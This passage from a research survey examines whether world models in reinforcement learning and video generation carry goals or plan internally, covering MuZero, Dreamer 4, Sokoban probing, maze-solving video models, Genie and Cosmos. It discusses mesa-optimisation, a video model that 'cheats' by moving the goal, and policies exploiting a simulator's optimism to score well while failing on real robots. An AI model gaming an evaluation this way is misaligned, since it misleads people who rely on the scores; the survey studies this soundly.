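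MuDreamer performs poorly when reward is sparse. On a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and gets no reward until it succeeds, it scored 582.0, compared with 792.9 in the older DreamerV3 result, and with driving videos it scored zero. A model that relies on reward to learn what matters has little to learn from until it receives some.

MuDreamer's decoder makes it a good test of what information value training keeps and discards, which is one side of studying value content. Burchi and Timofte didn't test the other side by comparing how well value can be read from models trained with and without the value loss. They also didn't look for planning or steering.

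### MuZero's model on actions its policy seldom takes

These ablations measure how well an agent does at the task it trained for. He and colleagues examined how MuZero's model copes with other behaviour. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without chance events, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Starting from states that the agents really reached, they compared what a sequence of actions earned in the game with what the model predicted it would earn:

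error = | Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₜ₊ₖ |

Here r is the real reward, r̂ is the predicted one, and k runs over the h steps of the sequence.

The first test used the agent's own behaviour, which should be the easiest case. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon was extended to ten steps, or five in Breakout, the same lengths over which the model had been unrolled in training. So a loss inspired by value equivalence did not produce a value-equivalent model, even for the policy that had gathered its data.

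Next they tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to get stronger as training went on, perhaps because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data less varied.

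He and colleagues also saved copies of each agent during training and used the model from one copy to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later. This limits planning, because a planner will not choose a good plan if the model doesn't assign it a high value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for good and bad play to earn different rewards.

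### Search without the policy's guidance

If the model is reliable only near the agent's habits, MuZero needs some way to keep its search there. In its search tree, MuZero next tries the action a with the highest

Q(z, a) + c × π(a | z) × √(Σ_b N(z, b)) / (1 + N(z, a))

where z is the latent state, Q is the estimated value of the action, N counts how often the search has tried an action, and c is a factor that grows slowly during the search. The policy network's probability π multiplies the bonus for exploring, so the search seldom tries actions that the policy considers unlikely.

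He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same π. They also replaced the value network's estimates at the ends of branches with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. In Cart Pole, the unguided search partly worked after some training, but much worse than the same search with the game's true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

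With the policy's guidance restored, planning improved on the policy network's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by far less than planning with the true rules did. In Breakout, it never did better than the policy alone. Measurements in Cart Pole showed that guidance helps because it keeps the search among action sequences that the policy favours, where the model's errors are smaller.

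MuZero's model thus reflects its policy. Anyone who could compare the model with the real game would learn a lot about what the agent usually does from where the predictions are accurate. This makes it harder to reuse the model with a different planner, because a planner with a new goal would reach states the old policy didn't visit, and the model's predictions would be bad there.

A world model can carry such an imprint without having a goal. Suppose a robot in a maze turns right 990 times and left 10 times. Each corridor has a door that is open half the time, and the robot's model is a table that counts how often each door was open. The typical error in its estimate is √(0.25/990), or about 0.016, for the right-hand door and √(0.25/10), or about 0.16, for the left-hand one. The error is about ten times larger for the corridor the robot avoids, but nobody would say the table has a goal of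 making the robot turn right.

He and colleagues also measured absolute errors, which treat overestimates and underestimates alike, so their results can't show whether the errors push the agent towards some outcome. They didn't vary whether the agent acted on the predictions either. Their experiment tests how well the model predicts value for unfamiliar behaviour, not whether it steers the agent. It also doesn't test for planning inside the model, because the search it manipulates is a separate program that calls the model. They do speculate that the model's main benefit is to give MuZero a more powerful representation of values and policies, which would allow for planning-like computation in the weights.

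It is also unclear how much of the imprint comes from MuZero's losses and how much from uneven data. Dreamer's model also learns from data recorded by a reward-seeking policy, so it might show a similar pattern. He et al. warn against applying their results to models with additional losses, and suspect that a richer signal such as image reconstruction would help a model generalise when data are scarce. Running their tests on a Dreamer model and a MuZero model trained on identical recordings would settle much of this question.

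### What reward-free pretraining gives Dreamer 4

The transformer in Dreamer 4 first learns from video and actions alone, so its Minecraft results indicate what a model learns before it receives any reward. Hafner and colleagues trained on 2,541 hours of human play, then tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes in new, randomly generated worlds. Three of the agents below learned by behavioural cloning (imitating the recorded actions), each starting from a different network.

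| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cloning from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Cloning from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Full Dreamer 4, after imagination training | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Starting from the world model raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%. Gemma 3 was trained with far more data and computing power, so learning to predict Minecraft seems to teach a network things about the game that are useful for acting in it.

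The comparison wasn't fully controlled. The policy trained from scratch saw only recordings in which the player accomplished one of the chosen tasks, whereas the world model had seen all the recordings. The cloning that started from the world model also used losses on reward and video, which may have helped. Hafner and colleagues did not test an agent whose world model learned from reward from the start. Their results show that reward-free pretraining is very useful, but leave open whether reward-shaped pretraining would have been better.

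The rise from 16.9% to 29.0% is more informative about separation, because the transformer was frozen during imagination training. The policy also became faster than the cloned policy it started from, taking 13.3 minutes on average to get an iron pickaxe instead of 17.0. It found diamonds in seven of the thousand episodes, which none of the cloned policies did. Hafner and colleagues measured all this in the real game, so these gains can't come from exploiting errors in the model. A policy can therefore improve considerably inside a world model that no longer adapts to it, although finding diamonds in 0.7% of episodes is still far below the level of experienced players, who need about 20 minutes to find one.

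The agent comparison is a weak test of goal-directedness. It shows that the pretrained transformer contains information that helps a policy succeed, which is value content in a loose sense, but we can't tell from the scores whether the transformer plans.

### A hundred hours of action labels

Recordings with actions are expensive, so Hafner and colleagues also tested how many the world model needs. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only some of those hours. Then they gave the model new scenes and action sequences, and compared the 16 frames it generated with the real ones. They measured pixel error (PSNR) and similarity of local structure (SSIM), on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them.

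With ten hours of actions, the model scored 53% on pixel error and 75% on structure. With a hundred hours, about 4% of the total, it scored 85% and 100%. In a harder test, the model received actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscapes and was tested in the Nether and the End, two regions with different scenery and materials that it had seen only in unlabelled video. It scored 76% and 80% there. What it had learned about the controls evidently carried over to unfamiliar places.

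This helps developers, because most of a world model's knowledge can come from ordinary video. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to keep other people's goals out of the model. In this set-up, 96% of the video had a placeholder instead of the players' actions, so the model had to predict what the players would do as well. Training mostly on such video is the cheapest way to build a world model, and it also gives the model the most practice at predicting people who are pursuing goals.

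Since one network handles both cases, a researcher could run a sharper test by showing it the same scene once with the real actions and once with the placeholder, and probing each time for information about the player's next moves and aims. If that information appeared mainly with the placeholder, that would suggest the network models the player. Hafner and colleagues measured only image accuracy, so nobody yet knows the result.

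### Reward-free models on new goals

If reward-shaped training drops details needed for later goals, as in the example of the two rooms, a reward-free model should do better when the goal changes. Several groups have worked on this since late 2025. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) argue in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that neural world models learn latent states tied to the training task. In their design, part of the latent state is a set of symbolic variables. The reward predictor uses only these variables, while the observations are reconstructed from the whole state. The agent can then adapt to a new reward without further experience, provided that the new reward depends on the same symbols. In the two-room example, someone would need to make the room's colour one of the symbols in advance.

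Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison, in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They blocked the task reward's gradients, as in the earlier ablations, but also changed how the data was gathered. Their agents explored to earn one of 24 intrinsic rewards, such as a bonus for situations that the world model predicts badly. A stop-gradient kept these rewards from training the world model directly. A separate policy learned the task in imagination, using a reward predictor that couldn't alter the model. This setup removes two of the routes by which task reward can enter the world model, the training loss and a task-seeking behaviour policy.

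On 25 simulated control tasks in which agents sensed their joint positions, many of the exploring agents matched those trained on the task reward throughout. Keller and colleagues then collected data with a two-legged robot in an environment meant for standing, and used the resulting model to train policies for standing, walking and running. The best reward-free models worked about as well for these tasks as task-supervised training did. Results depended on the choice of curiosity reward, and with camera images, models that reconstruct the images did best.

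Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools, was much harder. With the best reward-free model, an agent reached only 51% of a task-trained agent's score. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the game's long chains of achievements, which require more memory than the world model has. Another possible cause is that a curious agent rarely gets far along these chains, so it collects little data on the later stages. The task-trained agent differed in both its gradients and its data, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap. Training two models on the same exploratory recordings, one with reward gradients and one without, would separate the two effects.

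Starting from the reward-free model made further learning much faster. Keller and colleagues kept the best Craftax model and its recordings, added new policy, value and reward networks, and trained it on the task for 500,000 steps. It scored 15.8, against 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch, which would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match it. The pretrained model had already used 5 million steps of exploration, so pretraining saves steps overall only if several tasks share the model. The world model was also no longer trained separately in this second stage, because gradients from the task reward flowed into it.

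Keller and colleagues also found a risk in keeping the model frozen. In Craftax, longer training inside the frozen model improved the policy at first, but 500,000 updates brought no further improvement, and the agent then learned much less from real experience. They think the policy had become specialised to the parts of the game that the model had already learned.

The task did not influence these models or the choice of their data, so they would be the best available control for a probe of value content. If a probe could read value for walking as easily from a curiosity-trained model as from one trained to walk, reward would have added little value content. Keller and colleagues measured agents' performance but did not run such probes.

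Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, kept reward from shaping the world model in both stages of training. Their agent first drove around a simulated town for 500,000 steps, seeking situations where several small prediction networks disagreed about what would happen next. They then froze the world model and gave the agent 10,000 steps to learn lane following or collision avoidance, with a stop-gradient between the new reward predictor and the latent state. They report good collision avoidance in a second town where the agent had not trained. Their controlled comparison was with two other kinds of curiosity, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping reward out. The world model also learned to predict when an episode would end, and if crashes end episodes, that signal already contains some information about safe driving.

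Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, remove the reward entirely from an instruction-following robot's own training data. They train the world model on varied behaviour that serves no particular task, and use an off-the-shelf vision-language model to classify imagined attempts as successes or failures. The robot's policy can then practise a new task without new data for either model. They had to add a check that discards imagined sequences that seem unreliable.

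## Tests for planning inside trained networks

Removing a training signal shows how much an agent depends on it, but doesn't show what the network computes. A world model might or might not compare courses of action internally, regardless of whether it was trained with reward. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's activations. They have done this far more thoroughly for networks that choose actions than for networks that predict.

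### Probes and interventions

The simplest probe is linear. It gives each possible answer k a score

scoreₖ = wₖ · g

where g is a list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights fitted to labelled examples. The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading. If the readings are accurate on new examples, the information is present in g, but the network may not use it. Suppose one unit in the robot's network holds the direction of its next turn and drives the motors, while a second unit merely copies the first. A probe can read the turn from either unit, or partly from both, yet overwriting the copy would change nothing.

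An intervention tests for use. Researchers can add the probe's weights for answer k to the activations,

g′ = g + wₖ

and check whether the behaviour changes to match. A hard enough push in any direction will disrupt a network, so they also need to try random directions, and to count only the specific change that the edit should produce.

### Planning without a world model

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward, without a world model. The network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 activations for each square of the board.

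For each square, probes of the trained network predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Together, these predictions form a map of what the agent is going to do. They were far more accurate than those of similar probes applied to the board itself.

The maps changed as the network computed. In some levels the map first showed a direct route for a box, then a longer one because the direct route was blocked. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the map predicted the agent's later moves more accurately.

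To test whether the network used these maps, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. Along that route they added the probe's weights for "never", and at the start of the long one they added its weights for the correct direction. With edits to the third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 80.6% of cases. Random weights of about the same size worked in 27.8% of cases for the agent's route and 4.1% for the box's.

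Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard levels with a network of the same design. The probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The table gives the accuracy of four probes and how often edits based on each changed the agent's action as intended. F1 is an accuracy score with a maximum of 100. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any suitable alternative worked, because the agent resists pushes that would trap a box.

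| What the probe reads | F1 | Average effect of edits | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, but editing along it does almost nothing. A failed edit is also weak evidence. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the probes had put some of their weight on activations that were only correlated with the plan. Directly editing the activations that carry the agent's path raised the best-case success rate of edits to the agent's direction from 20.7% to 53.2%.

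This was possible because the plan was easy to locate. Of the network's 96 channels (32 in each of three layers), 59 represent paths. A high activation in a "right" channel at a given square means that a box or the agent will move right from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The weights between channels extend a path one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activations travel back along it and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. These weights encode where a move leads, so they are part of a transition model that the network learned without being given a world model.

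It is less clear whether this counts as search. The 2024 study found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search. The 2025 study argues that the path activations themselves work somewhat like values, and calls the network a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. That seems a reasonable description, since alternative paths coexist in the network and it chooses between them by their strength. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing channels, both paths stayed active. The inner objective differs slightly from the reward, because the reward deducts 0.1 points for each step while the path activations don't record length. The network still tends to choose short paths because they usually connect a box to a target first.

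A component's label therefore isn't enough to establish what it computes. But these networks were rewarded for solving puzzles that require planning, so their behavior doesn't show that a network trained only to predict will also plan.

Evidence from language models is more relevant, because most of their training consists of predicting text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests how they write the second line of a rhyming couplet by inserting activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, inserting them at the line break could switch the second line to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this worked only at the last word of the first line, which suggests that these models look back at that word instead of carrying a plan forward. A model trained mostly to predict can therefore hold a short plan, though picking a rhyme in advance doesn't show that it compared several.

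### What probes have found in world models

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied both tools to two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes on raw pixels or on an untrained network failed completely. Probes also recovered the game score almost perfectly, but they did so equally well from raw pixels, so this result reveals little about the models. The score measures only past reward, and Zhang did not probe for value, plans or intended actions.

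When Zhang pushed IRIS's activations further along a probe's direction, IRIS's predictions changed more. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban edits provide, because Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball appeared where the edit should have put it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. An edit must start the intended sequence of predictions, and its effect must be distinguishable from the effects of random edits and edits towards the wrong target.

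*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) provides some direct evidence that MuZero's latent states contain information about value. It plots these states for Mountain Car, a small control task. States with high and low value are often next to each other in the real task, but training strongly warped this layout in the latent space. Value-based training would be expected to have this effect, but the plots don't include a matching model trained without value for comparison.

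*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison. It trains several versions of a world model called LeWM. The basic version learns to predict the encoding of the next image and receives no reward. A separate planner tries out action sequences in the model and ranks them by how close the final predicted latent state is to that of a goal image. Adding two losses on the recorded actions raised the success rate on a block-pushing task from 49.3% to 92.7%, but linear probes for state, action, reward and value scored nearly the same in both versions.

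The losses had changed how the latent states were arranged. For example, if three plans would leave the block 1, 2 and 3 centimetres from its goal, their distances in latent space might be 5, 4 and 1. A probe can learn to convert these numbers into the right distances, but the planner picks the smallest latent distance and so chooses the worst plan. Equal probe scores therefore don't show that two training methods produced equivalent models. Comparisons between models trained with and without value have the same problem, because a value loss might change the arrangement without changing the information a probe can read.

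One version also learned to predict reward and value, but its targets used the wrong coordinates. Wang, Zuo and colleagues warn that its results therefore can't show what correct targets would do. They trained each version only once. Planning in their experiments happened outside the world model, so their probes don't test whether the model plans.

### Video models that solve mazes

Video models can be tested from the outside by giving them a picture of a maze and asking for a video of it being solved. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, asked Google's Veo 3 to move a red circle along the white paths to a green one. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5-by-5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 14% chance per attempt would be enough to produce Veo 3's 78%,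 since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

A language model rewrites the prompts before Veo receives them, and it might have supplied the maze solutions. Wiedemer and colleagues found that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the image alone, so the video model probably produced the route.

Newer models can also learn from examples. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) put solved examples into the prompt and tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 on realistic 9-by-9 hedge mazes. Omni's path errors fell gradually as examples were added, and it did significantly better with five examples than with none. Seedance tended to get worse with more examples.

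*ViDecide* (2026) trained video models directly on solutions to puzzles, then tested them on larger ones. In Sokoban, the training levels had up to three boxes and the test levels had four or five. In FlowFree, a puzzle about connecting coloured dots, the test board was larger than in training. Models that generated all frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generated one frame at a time solved 32–51%, and further training raised this to 38–74%. These models can't have memorised the routes, so they must have learned something general about how the puzzles work.

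### Planning, or predicting a solver?

A video model could produce a solved maze because it has learned what solvers do. When the prompt states that an elf reaches a gift, the model's task is roughly

p(video | maze, prompt) ∝ p(video | maze) × p(prompt | video)

The second factor favours videos in which the elf succeeds. The goal comes from the prompt, just as the goal of finding cheese belonged to the mouse. The model may still have to plan internally to find a route that works, but that would not show that the goal is its own.

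In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) looked for planning in Wan2.2-14B, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it over 40 steps. At each step, they decoded the model's current estimate of the finished video. On 4 by 4 mazes, an elf's movements at step 5 were already 93% similar to those in the final video. They call this early commitment to a plan.

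The route depended mostly on the starting noise. Adding fresh noise partway through changed the route by at most 25% on the study's measure, compared with 68% for new starting noise. On 8 by 8 mazes, videos picked at random succeeded only 3.9% of the time, whereas a model that compared routes well should find a working one from most starting noise. The success rate rose to 21.4% when a separate program, which knew where the lakes and the gift were, selected the most promising videos at an early stage. Much of the search therefore took place outside the model.

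Success fell below 10% for routes of 13 steps or more, probably because the videos were too short for the elf to arrive. In some failures, the gift moved closer to the elf, or a second elf appeared beside the gift. Newman and colleagues describe this as cheating, with the model putting the goal ahead of the rules. The formula above offers a simpler explanation, since a video with a moving gift also fits the prompt. Such changes are still a serious fault in a world model, because the requested outcome has altered the predicted physics. Dreamer 4's attention mask prevents a similar problem by hiding the task from the part of the network that predicts images.

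*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 72% of the 200 examples inspected, the early estimates showed several possible solutions at once, such as two routes through a maze, and all but one later faded. This would be internal planning if the network were evaluating the routes. The study mainly used a version of Wan2.2 tuned on reasoning videos, where the effect was much stronger than in ordinary video models. That may partly explain why Newman and colleagues saw early commitment instead.

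But several faint routes would also appear if the model were merely uncertain. A diffusion model trained with squared error learns to estimate the average of all the clean videos that fit the noisy one. If two routes are equally likely, the best estimate shows both at half strength, and the remaining noise then determines which one fades. Wang, Cai and colleagues reply that the alternatives are coherent and suited to the task, unlike ordinary blur, but an average of two sensible routes would look the same.

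They also replaced every frame with noise at a single step, which lowered the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Corrupting one frame at every step lowered it much less. This shows that the solution develops over the denoising steps and not frame by frame. It doesn't show that the network compares routes, because erasing all the frames would destroy a partly formed video either way. A test for comparison could block the favoured route inside the network and check whether the other one took over.

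Two other results suggest that ordinary video models look ahead less than their videos imply. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) changed the physical state of a scene and found that nine image-to-video models rarely updated the future correctly. Some produced nearly the same video even though the change should have affected what happened next. *Video-Mirai* (2026) probed two generators with the same architecture, one of which had extra training in foresight. The probe could reconstruct later frames well only from that generator's activations. Its reconstructions from the ordinary generator stayed close to the current frame. Even for the generator with foresight training, reading a likely future from the activations doesn't show that the network compared it with alternatives.

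### The missing experiment

Published tests of world models have covered objects, scores, physical plausibility and future frames. None of those described here addresses whether training on value causes a world model to plan. Testing this would require matched models, with the same probes and interventions applied to each.

Sokoban would be a good place to start, because researchers already know how a network that plays it represents a plan. A team could record games by skilled and random players and train several copies of a Dreamer-type model on the same recordings. Some copies would learn from observations alone, some from observations and reward, and some from observations, reward and value. Keller and colleagues already have most of the tools, including three ways of tying the latent state to the images, but their agents gathered different data, so the recordings would have to be held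 constant.

The team would use probes to decode the value of each position, the next push of each box, and pushes along routes that the player rejected. Running the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained network would show how much of this information can be decoded without a trained network. The team would then edit the decoded plan in each model, with equally large random and wrong-target edits as controls.

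The expected effect of editing a plan depends on whether the model receives the player's actions. If it does, the current board and the action determine the next board, so the edit should not change the prediction. If the edit made boxes drift towards their targets, the plan would be distorting the predicted physics. If the model doesn't receive the actions, the edit should change the player's predicted moves, which would show that the model uses a plan to predict the player.

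A final test would show whether that plan depends on the player's behavior or comes from the model's own training. The team could give each model the moves of a new player who keeps boxes away from the targets. After enough moves, a good predictor should represent routes that avoid the targets. If the observation-only models adapted but the value-trained models kept representing routes to the targets, that would be strong evidence that value training had given the world model a preference for those routes.

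## What large video world models show in use

The video world models that companies now release are much larger than a Sokoban network, and their developers publish little about what happens inside them. But many people use these models, and the models' mistakes are evidence about what they have learned. To interpret a mistake, it helps to know whether the model receives actions as input, because a model that doesn't must also predict what the people in its training recordings would do.

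### Genie, Cosmos and their inputs

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a user can move around in. *Genie* (2024) describes the first, which learned from 30,000 hours of internet videos of people playing 2D platform games. The videos didn't record which buttons the players pressed, so the system learned its own action codes. One network compares successive frames and assigns the change a code from a small set, and the predictor generates the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. Because the code supplies a choice that the model would otherwise have to predict, the model has to predict less of the player's behavior. This separation of player from game is imperfect, because a code stands for whatever best explains the change, which might be an enemy's move as well as the player's.

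Genie 3 followed in August 2025, and Google opened it to American subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Google announced the newest version, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*) and extended it to eligible Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026).

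Genie's researchers told heise online (*Like 2021 with LLMs*) that the model learns how a world changes when someone presses a button such as left, right or forward. The range of actions is still narrow. Hafner and colleagues could not test Genie 3 on Minecraft because Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Genie 4 users can also type changes while the scene is running.

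Genie 4 is also paired with a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which processes the frames as they arrive, plans steps and checks whether they were completed. The planning therefore happens in a known component, but the resulting scenes are no longer neutral forecasts. If a user asks for a character to climb a tower and the character slips, a guiding agent that checks for completion could keep prompting until the climb succeeds. That would suit a film-maker but ruin a test of whether a robot can climb. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more such "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie simulates the result.

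NVIDIA's Cosmos models are meant for robots and vehicles. *Welcome NVIDIA Cosmos 3* lists five uses of a single model, each with different inputs and outputs. Only one, forward dynamics, predicts video from actions. Briski (2026) later listed Cosmos 3.5 world models in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* on 21 October, and Joshi (2026) presented further Cosmos 3 models in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* on 5 November.

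*Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two approaches to simulation in the November models. Sim-Bimanual predicts camera frames directly from a robot's 59 joint values. With Sim-Transfer, a conventional physics simulator computes contacts and depth, and the network only turns the result into realistic pictures. O'Shei considers the second approach far more reliable for testing robots, because in the first, small physical errors compound from frame to frame. With the second approach, the network's predictions also can't determine whether a grip holds, as long as the tester reads the outcome from the simulator and not from the picture.

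| Model or mode | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Genie (2024) | Frames and learned action codes | Video |
| Genie 3 | Scene, camera movements, "interact" button | Video |
| Genie 4 | Scene, camera controls, text during the run | Video and sound |
| Cosmos 3, video model | Text, image or video | Video |
| Cosmos 3, vision-language model | Text and video | Text |
| Cosmos 3, forward dynamics | Actions, image and text | Video |
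| Cosmos 3, inverse dynamics | Text and video | Actions |
| Cosmos 3, policy | Image and text | Video and actions |
| Cosmos 3 Sim-Bimanual | Robot joint values | Video |
| Cosmos 3 Sim-Transfer | Output of a physics simulator | Video |

Forward dynamics is the Cosmos 3 mode closest to a plain world model, but it receives text as well as actions. Captions that describe how each video ends could cause the confusion that Dreamer 4's attention mask prevents. The model might then show a lifted cup whenever the text mentions one, whatever the arm does. A developer could check for this by changing the text while keeping the image and actions fixed.

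The training recipe for the interactive models also affects Byrnes's gradient argument, which assumes that the model learns from recorded observations that its predictions can't change. O'Shei reports that NVIDIA trains the final, faster version on its own generated history so that long sequences stay stable. An early frame then affects how hard the later ones are to get right. If the gradient flows back through the generated frames, training would favor early frames that make later ones easier, and the model could learn, for instance, to let a complicated object drift out of view. The loss on the early frame would work against this. Any such behavior would also have developed to make the model's own video easier to continue, not to affect anything outside it.

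### A thousand successful grasps

A world model can receive actions as input and still make predictions that don't depend on them. Suppose a laboratory records a robot trying to pick up a cup 1,000 times. Skilled operators guide the gripper to within a centimetre of the cup's centre every time, and every grasp succeeds.

One model learns that a grasp works when the gripper is close to the centre of the cup, while another learns that cups rise whenever grippers close. Both give every recorded outcome a probability of 1, so both have zero loss and training doesn't favour the first. A new policy then practises in the second model. Half its grasps miss the centre by three centimetres and fail in reality, so its true success rate is 50%, but inside the model it is 100%. Practising there won't improve the policy's aim, because bad grasps get the same reward as good ones.

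Adding failures can make the action useful for prediction, even when the added grasps are less than a tenth of the data. Suppose the laboratory records another 100 grasps with the gripper placed off-centre, and 90 of them fail. A model that doesn't use the gripper's position can do no better than give every grasp a 92% chance of success (1,010 in 1,100), and its average loss is 0.41 bits per grasp. A model that uses the position can predict certain success near the centre and a 10% chance elsewhere, which lowers the average loss to 0.04 bits.

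Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, call the missing property "intervention sensitivity" and count it among the capabilities that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor. Image quality doesn't show whether a model has this property, since the second model could render every cup perfectly and still lack it.

This optimism has a different cause from that in the example of the two bears, where the actor had information that the model lacked. Here the model has all the relevant information, but the recorded data contains no failures. The operators wanted to lift cups, and their skill determined which outcomes were recorded, so their goal has shaped the model's errors.

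Driving data could cause the same problem. A car fleet records many near misses and few crashes, so a model may learn that other drivers always brake in time. Companies use learned simulators partly to fill such gaps. Waymo built one on top of Genie 3 so that its cars could practice for tornadoes and encounters with elephants, according to *What Should a Robot Dream About?*, an essay by a robotics researcher. But a simulator that can generate these rare scenes may still predict too few crashes when the car brakes late.

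### How Dreamer 4 limits optimism

When Hafner and colleagues turn Dreamer 4's video predictor into an agent, half of the training sequences are ones in which the player accomplishes a task. These are useful for learning what to do, but would give a misleading picture of how often things work out. Suppose players who dig at a certain kind of spot find iron 10% of the time. In sequences that someone selected for finding iron, they find it every time. A model that learned from equal numbers of digs of each kind would predict iron with a probability of

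0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

and a policy practising inside it would waste a lot of time digging there.

Hafner and colleagues therefore apply the dynamics loss only to the other half, "to avoid optimistic generations". They sample this half uniformly from all the recorded play, which returns the probability in the example to 10%.

Uniform sampling takes almost no extra work, and other developers who mix successful demonstrations into their data could use it too. But it restores only the proportions in the original recordings. It would change nothing in the laboratory with 1,000 perfect grasps, because there are no failures to sample. Dreamer 4's players also knew the controls, so their recordings may contain few of the mistakes that a half-trained policy makes.

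### Grading robots inside a model

Optimism matters most when developers use a world model to decide whether a policy is good enough. Tests on real robots are slow and expensive, and *What Should a Robot Dream About?* describes a growing number of systems that run the tests in a learned simulator instead. WorldEval ranks policies entirely inside a world model, and Google has scored its Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator based on Veo. The robot company 1X wanted a simulator because it is hard to tell on hardware whether a new version of a policy is better. The same policy can get worse over 50 days merely because the lighting changes. 1X also reported that objects vanished and plates hung in the air in its simulator.

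According to the essay, the world model often shares its training data, and therefore its blind spots, with the policies it grades. "A policy that exploits the model's optimism" can do very well in imagination and fail on the robot. The essay says benchmarks have already documented a gap between imagined and real success. It recommends running a few real trials to check whether the policies rank in the same order as they do in the model.

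That check is useful for choosing between policies but of little use for judging whether any of them is safe to use. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 50% and 20% of the time on the robot, and the model scores them at 95%, 90% and 85%. The model ranks them correctly but overestimates the worst one by 65 percentage points. A fourth policy, trained inside the same model, might score 99% there and succeed only 10% of the time on the robot, because its training rewarded it for exploiting the model's errors. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen even if the model has no goal. Developers who want to rely on the scores themselves would have to compare them with real success rates, and include policies trained inside the model in that comparison.

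### Sixteen tasks in Minecraft

A person can also test a world model by trying to do something in it. Hafner and colleagues had a player attempt 16 tasks inside several Minecraft world models, using a mouse and keyboard. The tasks included digging a pit, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. Each attempt started from a single image, and the player had to get the model to show the task completed.

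| World model | Tasks completed | Video the model can look back on |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 14 of 16 | 9.6 seconds |
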